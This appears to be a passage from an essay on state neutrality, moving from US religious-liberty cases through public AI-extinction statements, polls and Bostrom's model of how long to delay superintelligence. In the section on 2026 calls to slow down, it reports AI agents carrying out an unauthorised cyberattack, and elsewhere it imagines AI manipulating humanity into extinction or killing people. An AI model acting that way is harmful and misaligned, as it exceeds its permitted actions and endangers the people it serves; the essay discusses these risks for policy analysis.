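The test is useful, but it gives a reason for suspicion rather than proof. Some of the French exemptions have innocent explanations. A surgeon's mask protects the patient, and a festival lasts a few days, so the police can plan for it. Legislators weighing such benefits one by one might conceivably have written the same list without thinking about Islam. Applied strictly, the test may also condemn laws that few people think are insincere. Brown says a state should treat two comparably dangerous substances alike, but Oregon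 banned peyote while letting adults drink alcohol, which damages health on a much larger scale.

Brown himself discusses a more serious limit, which is that general applicability doesn't protect people whom a rule burdens far more than others. In one example, a soccer association forbids players under eighteen to wear clothing that is likely to cause injury, and a serious study finds that head coverings make injuries to the head and neck much more likely. The rule therefore covers every kind of head covering, without exceptions. The association's reason is neutral and it has no hidden aim, but the rule burdens a girl who wears a hijab far more than it burdens her teammates. Brown also borrows an example about Wiccans. If their religion were the only one that required open flames indoors, a building code that banned such flames would burden only them.

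He therefore treats neutral reasons and aims as necessary but not sufficient for a just law. When a rule made in good faith burdens some people more heavily than others, he wants officials to ask whether the state's interest is compelling, whether a less restrictive rule would serve it, and whether an exemption would shift the burden to others. For example, if a manufacturer designed a safe sports hijab, the association would no longer have a good reason to ban it.

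A state can also satisfy the test by banning more. France could have removed the carnival exemption from its ban on face coverings, but Muslim women would have been no freer than before.

### Limits on worship during the pandemic

In 2020 state governors restricted most places where people gather, to slow the spread of COVID-19. South Bay United Pentecostal Church in California asked the Supreme Court to suspend a rule that limited attendance at worship to 25% of a building's capacity, up to 100 people. In May the Court refused by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts compared church services with lectures, concerts, films and spectator sports, which California restricted at least as severely. He thought grocery shops, banks and laundromats were different, because their customers do not gather in large groups or stay close together for long. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in dissent, compared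 churches with supermarkets, restaurants, offices and hair salons, none of which had a 25% cap.

The Court turned away a similar case from Nevada that summer. But by November Justice Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and a new majority of five blocked New York's limits on worship, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*.

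New York had divided areas with many infections into coloured zones, and it limited religious services to 10 people in red zones and 25 in orange zones. Businesses that the state called essential had no such limit, even in red zones, and in orange zones even non-essential businesses could decide how many people to admit. In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), the majority noted that the essential businesses included all chemical and microelectronics plants and all transport facilities. It concluded that the state had singled out houses of worship for especially harsh treatment.

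Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that these were the wrong comparisons. Medical experts had warned against large groups talking and singing together indoors for long periods, as audiences and congregations do and customers in a bicycle repair shop do not. New York had closed its cinemas and concert halls completely, so by her comparison it had treated worshippers better than audiences.

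California's next dispute was over a rule that allowed members of no more than three households to gather in a private home. The rule applied to all gatherings, including Bible study, prayer meetings and birthday parties. In *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021), five justices blocked it for religious gatherings, pointing out that more than three households could still mix in shops, hair salons, cinemas and indoor restaurants.

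Under the majority's rule, a regulation is not neutral and generally applicable whenever it treats "any comparable secular activity" more favourably than religious exercise. The state cannot defend such a regulation by showing that it treats other comparable secular activities as badly as religious exercise, as Duncan (2021) records in *Tandon v Newsom Applies Cuomo*. The Network for Public Health Law's *Tandon v. Newsom* adds that courts must judge comparability by the risks that activities pose, not by people's reasons for gathering.

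Justice Elena Kagan thought California had complied with the Constitution because it treated religious and secular gatherings at home identically. The state did not have to treat "apples and watermelons" alike, she wrote, and she accused the majority of ignoring the factual record. The lower court had found that people at home tend to talk for longer, in smaller and worse ventilated rooms, and that officials can hardly make them wear masks there. If those findings were right, a living room was more dangerous than a hair salon with the same number of people in it.

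Both sides in these cases claimed to apply the principle of equal treatment, but they disagreed about which activities were comparable to worship. The principle alone could not settle that question. General applicability has this weakness as a test, and so does Brown's definition, because "similar actions that equally threaten this same interest" does not specify how to measure the threat.

### The Smith rule in 2025 and 2026

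The Court has not overruled *Smith*, but the rule now protects fewer laws. A single exemption can make a law count as non-neutral, in which case Scalia's reasoning no longer protects it, and most laws have exemptions. In 2025 the justices also avoided the rule in *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, a case about parents in Maryland who wanted, for religious reasons, to withdraw their children from lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters. Kim (2025), in *The Erosion of Smith*, argues that the Court applied its strictest test because of the kind of burden on the parents, without relying on any failure of neutrality or general applicability.

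New York requires schoolchildren to be vaccinated, with medical exemptions but no religious ones. Amish parents and schools challenged the law and lost. On 8 December 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Miller v. McDonald*, the Supreme Court set aside the ruling against them and told the lower court to reconsider the case in light of *Mahmoud*.

A Colorado case, *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy*, may settle more about when a law is generally applicable. The state pays for up to 15 hours of preschool a week and requires every participating school to give children an equal opportunity to enrol, whatever their or their parents' sexual orientation or gender identity. Two Catholic parish preschools refused to promise this and asked for an exemption. The Court agreed in April 2026 to hear the case but declined to consider whether to overrule *Smith*, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy noted in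 *The Court Has No Interest In Overruling Smith* (2026). The Court will consider how closely an exempted secular activity must match the religious one before a law loses its general applicability.

At the hearing on 3 November 2026, most of the justices seemed to favour the preschools. Some of the discussion was the familiar argument about exemptions. Dunn's *More First Amendment Folly in Colorado* reports that Kavanaugh noted the state lets preschools give priority to children whose parents will be more involved, which works against single parents. But several justices were more interested in effects the state could foresee. Justice Samuel Alito said that anyone could have anticipated a "very severe impact on certain religions" (Walsh, 2026, *Can This Religious Preschool Exclude LGBTQ Families and Still Get State Funding?*). Barrett asked how excluding Catholic schools differs from imposing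 a condition that the state knows they cannot accept.

According to Chalkbeat's *The Supreme Court debated Colorado's Catholic preschool case* (2026), Alito also imagined a rule that every slaughterhouse must make animals unconscious before killing them, which he said would outlaw kosher and halal slaughterhouses. Unlike Hialeah's ordinances, such a rule could be sincere and apply to everyone. If the Court decides that a foreseeable and severe burden is enough, American law will have moved towards Denise Réaume's presumption in favour of accommodating people whom a law burdens unevenly, though only for religion. Kagan resisted this, saying that the state treats the Catholic schools like everybody else and that they want a special accommodation.

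The hearing may be a poor guide to the reasoning in the judgment. New Ways Ministry, a Catholic organisation that filed a brief supporting Colorado, expects a decision by the end of the Court's term, usually in June (*Supreme Court Justices Appear Sympathetic to Catholic Preschools in Colorado Dispute*, 2026).

### What an emergency adds

Hardly anyone in the pandemic cases disputed the reason for the rules. The majority in the New York case accepted that slowing the spread of COVID-19 was a compelling interest. There was some dispute about the governor's aims, because he had made remarks that could suggest he was targeting ultra-Orthodox Jews, but the majority said it would reach the same result without those remarks. Agreement about the reason settled little, because the justices still had to decide which activities were as dangerous as worship and whether the state's exemptions were allowed.

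A state may exempt an activity because it is safer, or because it is too important to stop even though it is just as dangerous. New York's term "essential" refers to importance. Nobody is likely to object to keeping food shops and hospitals open, since people need food and medicine whatever they value. The state can defend keeping factories open in a similar way, because wages and supplies are useful to people with almost any values. But a believer may think communal worship more essential than microelectronics, and officials who rank the factory higher come close to judging what makes a life worth living. Kennedy had similarly complained in *Lukumi* that Hialeah treated religious reasons for killing an animal as less important than secular ones.

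The rule in *Tandon* avoids this ranking by comparing only risks. Read literally, however, it makes a crowded hospital comparable to a crowded church. The state would then have to meet the strictest standard to justify treating them differently. It could presumably do so for a hospital, but perhaps not for a chemical plant.

Blackmun's argument in *Smith* suggests that the state should weigh a congregation's inconvenience against only the extra infections it would cause by admitting, say, 50 worshippers instead of 10. In an emergency, it is also tempting to count the whole death toll. Nobody could estimate the extra infections well in 2020, so the burden of proof could decide a case. In May, Roberts was willing to defer to elected officials while the science was uncertain. By the following April, the majority was requiring the state to show that worship was more dangerous than the activities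 it allowed, even when people took the same precautions.

The justices also had to decide the worship cases quickly, on emergency applications and without the usual hearing, while governors were still changing the rules. New York had moved the churches and synagogues in question out of the strictest zones before the Court ruled, and Roberts dissented because he saw no need to act. The majority in *Tandon* answered this kind of argument by saying that officials who kept "moving the goalposts" could bring the restrictions back at any time. Courts may therefore review a temporary rule only after it has done most of its harm, or block it before anyone knows whether it was necessary.

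Lawmakers regulating AI to prevent a catastrophe would have less evidence than officials had in 2020, when epidemiologists could count deaths and trace outbreaks to particular gatherings. No one has comparable data on a catastrophe that has never happened. If legislators exempt smaller AI developers, they have to estimate whether those developers' models are less dangerous, and the larger firms will question the estimate. Those firms cannot appeal to the Free Exercise Clause. American courts usually require little more than a rational basis when a law burdens one business more than another, so the firms would mostly have to take complaints of unequal treatment to the legislature.

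## Public statements on the risk of extinction from AI

Legislators need a reason for a policy before they can decide who should bear its burden, and most people who fear an AI catastrophe offer human survival as that reason. Since 2023, scientists, executives and public figures have signed several short statements about the dangers of advanced AI, although they disagree about what governments should do.

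### Three statements

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside" dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of the AI developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

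The sentence proposes no policy. It also does not explain why extinction would be bad, presumably because its drafters thought this was obvious. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers believed that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and they wanted to "open up discussion". The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war suggests that AI deserves serious public money and attention, but governments deal with those two dangers in very different ways.

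The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, goes much further. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and until there was "strong public buy-in". The preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity to possible extinction. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

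The signatories are a mixed group. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex alongside Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump. Their reasons also vary, as the quotations in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) show. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore considers superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to AI that imitates people and makes money from advertisements.

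Russell's reason and a concern for civil liberties both look neutral, but Moore's reason may depend on his religion. Moore does nothing wrong by signing on religious grounds, because Rawls's demand for public reasons does not apply to private citizens. A government that adopted the prohibition would need a reason more like Russell's. It would also have to decide how to recognise superintelligence before anyone had built it, who would enforce the prohibition, and what would count as scientific agreement.

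On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the U.S. government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces better AI systems. The letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch, according to The Next Web (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The software developer Simon Willison reported a later count of 1,324, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

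The signatories' stated reason was that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). Competition makes it hard for any company to buy time alone. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no single lab "can afford to pull the brake". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause, and the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reads it as a request to prepare mechanisms for later use.

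Having time to deal with a danger is useful on almost any conception of the good, so this reason also looks neutral. The tools could still have uneven effects. A mechanism that slowed everyone at the frontier of AI might protect the companies already there from competitors, and many of the signatories work for those companies.

### What the polls measure

The Future of Life Institute (2025) polled 2,000 U.S. adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, shortly before it launched its statement. It found that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo, which the institute described as fast, unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not establish this, because the other 95% presumably include people who were unsure and people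 who would welcome fast development under some regulation.

The AI Policy Institute (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely U.S. voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, and tested whether rewording its questions changed their preferences. A majority preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or no regulation. This result may be consistent with the earlier poll, despite the apparent conflict. Russell says that the prohibition he signed is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Someone who agrees with "not until it is safe" may have such a requirement in mind, and may reject an "outright ban" because it seems to have no end.

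Both organisations work on the risks of advanced AI, so their findings are worth comparing with a university's. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) describes U.S. adults' views of the implications of AI as mixed.

Scientific agreement, one of the two conditions for lifting the prohibition, might not bring about the other, public support. In a further analysis of its poll, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that one in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, so much of the public could remain opposed even if most scientists were satisfied.

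Polls also measure popularity, which is different from neutrality. A majority may support an established church, for example, when a minority is right to demand religious liberty. Whether survival is a neutral reason depends on what someone must believe to accept it.

### Why survival looks like a neutral reason

Almost every way of life requires people to be alive. Most ideals also require other people to stay alive. For example, a monastery needs novices, and a mother wants her children to outlive her.

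The philosopher Émile Torres calls the core of this agreement the "consensus view", which holds that human extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it made people suffer or cut their lives short against their will. Someone can accept this without thinking that humanity has a special place in the universe, or that it would be a loss if future generations never existed.

This bare survival reason differs from the longtermist reason. Longtermists are particularly concerned with making humanity's distant future go well, and many of them think the worst thing about extinction would be the loss of all the happy lives that could have followed. Unlike the bare reason, the longtermist reason relies on a disputed view about the value of creating people.

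People can also agree on a policy without agreeing on the reason. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommend this approach to researchers who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its distant dangers. Both groups might support limits on military AI, for example, or measures against AI-generated disinformation. Lawyers call this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people set aside a theoretical dispute because they are unlikely to resolve it soon and share an urgent practical problem. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one such achievement.

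Stix and Maas see a broad similarity between incompletely theorized agreements and Rawls's overlapping consensus. But Rawls wanted citizens to share a conception of justice, which would help them settle new questions together. An incompletely theorized agreement may cover a single policy, so it offers less guidance when circumstances change.

Stix and Maas themselves warn that such agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out when they will break down. The *Statement on Superintelligence* shows how this might happen. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public came to accept it, Russell's stated reason for the prohibition would no longer apply. Moore might still think the machines immoral, so the two men could disagree about ending the prohibition even though they agree on starting it.

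Stix and Maas also warn about vague principles. People may agree that developers should be "responsible" and then do nothing, while the appearance of agreement discourages them from discussing their differences. Stix and Maas therefore want agreements tied to concrete policies. By that standard, the one-sentence statement of 2023 is a weak agreement, though it may have made stronger ones easier to reach.

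### A calculation for people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. They rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead of the longtermist argument, which they think is a poor guide for a democracy because many people reject its premise and it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk.

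They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take most of their risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the combined risk is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. Since the world has fewer than nine billion people, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

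Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of precautions, including vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. On average, that would save 181,500 American lives.

They price those lives using the value of a statistical life, which American agencies estimate from what people will pay, or give up in wages, for a slightly lower risk of death. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if only the benefit to them is counted.

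They chose these assumptions to be cautious, and with figures they consider more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost. But the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk is a judgment that nobody can check against past catastrophes. On the cautious assumptions, the package is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.06 percentage points.

The calculation doesn't depend on any ideal of how to live, because it bases the price of safety on citizens' own choices. It also shows that people need to agree on very little to justify a cheap precaution. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package. On the same cautious assumptions, that spending would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe in the coming decade.

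A pause or a prohibition would need a separate assessment, because the package contains neither. Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive living people of cures and consumer goods. Anyone using their method to defend a pause would have to include the costs of delay, which could be far larger than $10 billion.

Shulman and Thornley do leave room for the longtermist reason. Some precautions, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, would do little for most people alive today. They would have the government fund these precautions to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them out of moral conviction. An average of $5 per American would raise $1.65 billion a year. Their proposal resembles Rawls's exchange branch, except that a general tax for refuges would also take money from people who place no value on them.

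### People who would accept the end of humanity

Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, only the process can be bad, because once everyone is dead nobody is left to suffer the loss. On further-loss views, the state is bad as well, perhaps because it rules out future happiness or leaves science and other human projects unfinished. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, because life contains too much suffering or because humans do so much damage to other species.

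Most pro-extinctionists accept the consensus view. The philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if humanity died out, but he wants people to bring this about by not having children, and he opposes killing anyone. A few fringe writers support killing everyone. They reject the bare survival reason, but on Patten's account the state does not owe neutrality to an ideal like theirs.

The agreement no longer holds if nobody is killed. Torres imagines an AI that persuades everyone, by good arguments, to stop having children, so that humanity disappears over 120 years. Someone with an equivalence view sees nothing bad in this. Most pro-extinctionists would welcome it, and longtermists would consider it a tragedy. A law to prevent it would need a justification other than the consensus view, such as a worry that the AI had manipulated people.

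Some philosophers use "humanity" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Under that definition, machines that counted as such descendants could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction. Two people may therefore both say that we should avoid human extinction, even though one of them hopes that AI will eventually replace us.

The bare reason gives clear grounds for preventing the violent version of this future, because the machines would kill people against their will, however valuable the machines might be. But if people gradually chose to have fewer children and leave the world to machines, it would give no grounds for stopping them. Those who want our species to continue for its own sake would have to defend a conception of the good.

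Others dissent for a different reason. They accept that life is valuable but deny that we should always act to save as much of it as possible. Philosophers describe this as honouring a value instead of promoting it. A pacifist honours life by refusing to kill, even when killing one person would save several others. Such a person may be especially hostile to companies that risk other people's lives. But she will not accept that a lower risk of extinction justifies every means of achieving it, so she may oppose a survival-first policy that violates someone's rights.

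### The charge of techno-utopianism

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that much research on existential risk depends on an unusual view of the future, which they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines longtermism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should create as much well-being as possible) and transhumanism (the view that there is value in turning humans into something more capable).

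Cremer and Kemp find this view in definitions of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition covers both premature extinction and the permanent destruction of intelligent life's potential for desirable development. His examples include a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", meaning extremely advanced control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that humanity could live sustainably and fairly for another billion years without much new technology, and this definition would put that outcome in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

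A permanent ban on superintelligence might prevent technological maturity. On Bostrom's definition, the ban could then itself be an existential catastrophe, even if everyone lived long and happy lives under it. A government that justified its AI policy by appealing to lost potential would therefore be relying on one conception of the good over others.

Ord tries to avoid this problem by leaving humanity's potential undefined. He wants us to make ourselves safe first and then reflect together on what future to aim for. Cremer and Kemp reply that we cannot identify threats to our potential until we know what it is. Their objection seems right for some threats, such as the permanent loss of industrial technology, which many people might not regret. It is less convincing for extinction, which would prevent almost any future that people might choose.

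Cremer and Kemp concede that most people would probably agree on avoiding extinction, and they recommend studying extinction separately from the question of which futures are desirable. Their criticism therefore applies to the longtermist reason for avoiding extinction, but not to the reason based on survival alone. The 2023 statement is about extinction and does not mention lost potential.

Their criticism also points to a weakness in Shulman and Thornley's figures. Ord's 10% for AI is an estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe, which can include permanent dystopias that most people survive, but Shulman and Thornley treat it as the chance that AI kills at least five billion people. If some of the 10% covers futures in which people survive with little power, an American's risk of death is lower than they calculate. Their case for the package is less affected by this problem because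 it depends on how much the precautions reduce the risk, not directly on the total risk.

Some evidence suggests that the longtermist reason is not widely shared until someone suggests it. Shulman and Thornley report a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when researchers asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. People may have been thinking more carefully, or they may have been responding to the prompt. Either way, a government could not assume that most citizens already held the view.

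### The "illusion of neutrality"

AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, makes a related objection in its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Müller and Spielkamp accept that future people matter and that AI may have serious long-term risks, but they object to how longtermists weigh those risks. They argue that if we multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future lives, no harm to people alive today can compare with the result.

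Müller and Spielkamp call this an "illusion of neutrality". Almost everyone agrees that extinction is bad, and the mathematics looks impartial, but the method favours values that are easy to count. Someone who thinks that governments must never violate human dignity has no number to put into the calculation, so her view loses even though no one has shown that it is wrong.

This is a good objection to the longtermist calculation. It has much less force against Shulman and Thornley's argument, which counts only the deaths of living people and gives them the usual monetary value, so other benefits can outweigh them. They also propose that longtermists keep to cost-benefit analysis when they try to influence governments. At least in politics, that counts against Müller and Spielkamp's claim that longtermists cannot treat present harms as comparably important without giving up their method.

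Cost-benefit analysis still has trouble with dignity and rights. A government can reduce this problem by deciding which rights it will not violate and then using cost-benefit analysis to choose among the policies that respect those rights. It would have to decide which rights to protect on grounds other than cost-benefit analysis.

Müller and Spielkamp also worry that, even if survival is a neutral reason, officials who spend all their time on extinction may neglect discrimination by AI systems or the spread of data centres. Here they object to the priority given to survival. The Center for AI Safety can reply that its press release also called for action on the harms that AI already causes. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, wanted companies and governments to confront the threat to human existence while they dealt with more immediate risks. Some policies, such as the limits on military AI that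 Stix and Maas discuss, would help with both. But money and legislative time are limited, and a government with a neutral reason to prevent extinction must still decide how much of either to spend on it.

They also suspect that companies like to talk about extinction because it does not threaten their business. This may be true of some companies, but a prohibition on superintelligence would threaten the business of any company trying to build it.

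### From a shared reason to a policy

People who want to stay alive may still disagree about how great the danger is. Ord estimates the risk from AI at 10% over a century. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median estimate was 5% for extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment. They caution that researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording. The disagreement hardly matters for a cheap precaution, which is justified if the risk exceeds some low value. The more a policy costs, the more its justification depends on the size of the risk, which nobody knows.

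People who agree that extinction would be terrible may still disagree about how much safety is worth. A value of $7 million per statistical life implies that an average person would pay about $7,000 to lower their risk of death by 0.1 percentage points. Many would pay less, including some who cannot afford that much, and a patient waiting for a new drug may see a delay as the greater danger.

People who agree that extinction should be prevented may still disagree about the means. Cremer and Kemp note that some people find a proposal for worldwide surveillance against catastrophe appealing while others find it appalling. The public statements show a milder version of the same disagreement. Hinton, Bengio and Amodei all signed the one-sentence statement of 2023. Hinton and Bengio later called for a prohibition on superintelligence, whereas Amodei signed a request for tools that would let governments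 and companies control the pace of development. A person could fully accept the 2023 statement and support either policy, or neither.

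## Pausing AI development and the cost of delay

A government could defend pausing or slowing AI development solely as a way to keep people alive, which is about as neutral a reason as it could give. But people would continue to die of cancer and heart disease during the delay, and advanced AI might have saved some of them. A pause could therefore make some people safer while shortening the lives of others.

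### Calls to slow down in 2026

People who want to slow AI down ask for very different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book for a global ban on advanced AI. The employees who signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked only for tools that would make a later slowdown possible. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had signed the letter, asked for the slowdown itself. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

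Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* gives Amodei's two main reasons for slowing AI development. The first is that AI systems are getting better at developing more advanced AI, so progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second is an incident involving the companies OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents carried out an unauthorised cyberattack.

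According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. He did not ask anyone to stop training models, but he thought that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

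He also acknowledged the harm a delay might do. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this did not commit him to any policy. Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to protect American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

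In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also argued that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it. But Amodei is surely right that a delay is worth something only if it changes the odds. How much it has to change them depends on what people lose by waiting.

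### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how delay would affect people who are already alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

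He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes the average person has 40 years left without it. If the launch didn't kill everyone, people would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country for as long as they lived, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

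Bostrom also considers waiting, since the choice is not only between now and never. Each year of waiting lets safety researchers reduce the risk by some fraction, but people keep dying in the meantime. The table shows some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when the only goal is to maximise the expected years of life of people now living.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
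|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The reductions are proportional, so a 10% reduction lowers a 20% risk to 18%. The longest delays occur when the starting risk is high and researchers make steady, moderate progress, because very slow progress usually makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary.

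The equations behind the table imply that waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to (*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*), where *m₀* is the yearly death rate now, *m₁* is the rate after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. With Bostrom's death rates and a 10% yearly reduction, that is about 19%. Below that level, the average person would lose more by waiting than by going ahead, though Bostrom doesn't claim that a 19% chance of killing everyone is safe.

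The best delay also depends on how people value the future. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If people care 3% less about each successive year, it rises to 11.3 years, because centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, it falls to 6.7 years. If people value each additional year less the longer they live as well, as Bostrom thinks most do, it rises to 8.4 years. The answer varies much more if safety work achieves nothing. At the same starting risk, it is then best to launch immediately if people don't discount the future, but never to launch if they discount it by 3% a year.

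Poor health shortens the best delay. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system already exists, the starting risk is 80%, and the best delay is 6.3 years. Doubling everyone's yearly risk of death from 2.5% to 5% cuts the delay to 2.6 years. If medicine had already lowered mortality as much as superintelligence would, the best delay would be 18 years. Bostrom expects the same pattern within a population, where the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy, at least if they care only about themselves.

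Bostrom also uses his scenarios to consider when to pause. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can test the finished system, so he would develop it quickly and then delay wide use for some months or a few years. Amodei wants to gain time before models reach critical levels of capability, because he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from existing models. If he is right about that, slowing down sooner would often be better under Bostrom's equations.

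Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do harm in ways his equations leave out. Development might move to less scrupulous countries, or into military programmes if the pause exempted national security. A temporary pause might become permanent. He therefore says his results alone do not support any particular policy.

### The worse off, and how long a life should be

Many people think a government should give extra weight to those who are worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because people who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from abundance, and those who are dying cannot wait for a safer one. People in poor countries also have fewer years left on average, according to Bostrom, because their life expectancy is so much lower, even though their populations are younger.

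Prioritarians also have to decide who counts as worse off. Choosing the people with the fewest years left gives the old extra weight and moves the best launch date closer, while choosing those who have lived the fewest years gives the young extra weight. Bostrom rejects the second measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill them both at 30, and a single dose of medicine that would let either of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived fewer years.

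The "full cup" view, as Bostrom calls it, is a harder case for him. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that adds little. This would make the best delay significantly longer, since the old would gain little from superintelligence and the young would be risking the decades that matter most. Bostrom suspects that people find the view attractive because old age now usually brings pain and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Those patients clearly wanted to go on living, but they were thinking about one more year, so we can infer little from their answers about whether a nine-hundredth year would be worth having.

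People's conceptions of the good differ on the value of a much longer life. One person may hope to live for a thousand years, while another thinks that a life needs an ending, or that the better life comes after death. A government that refused to pause because of the value of 1,400-year lives would side with the first person. It could give a more neutral reason by counting only benefits that nearly everyone wants, such as a cure for someone who gets cancer at 60.

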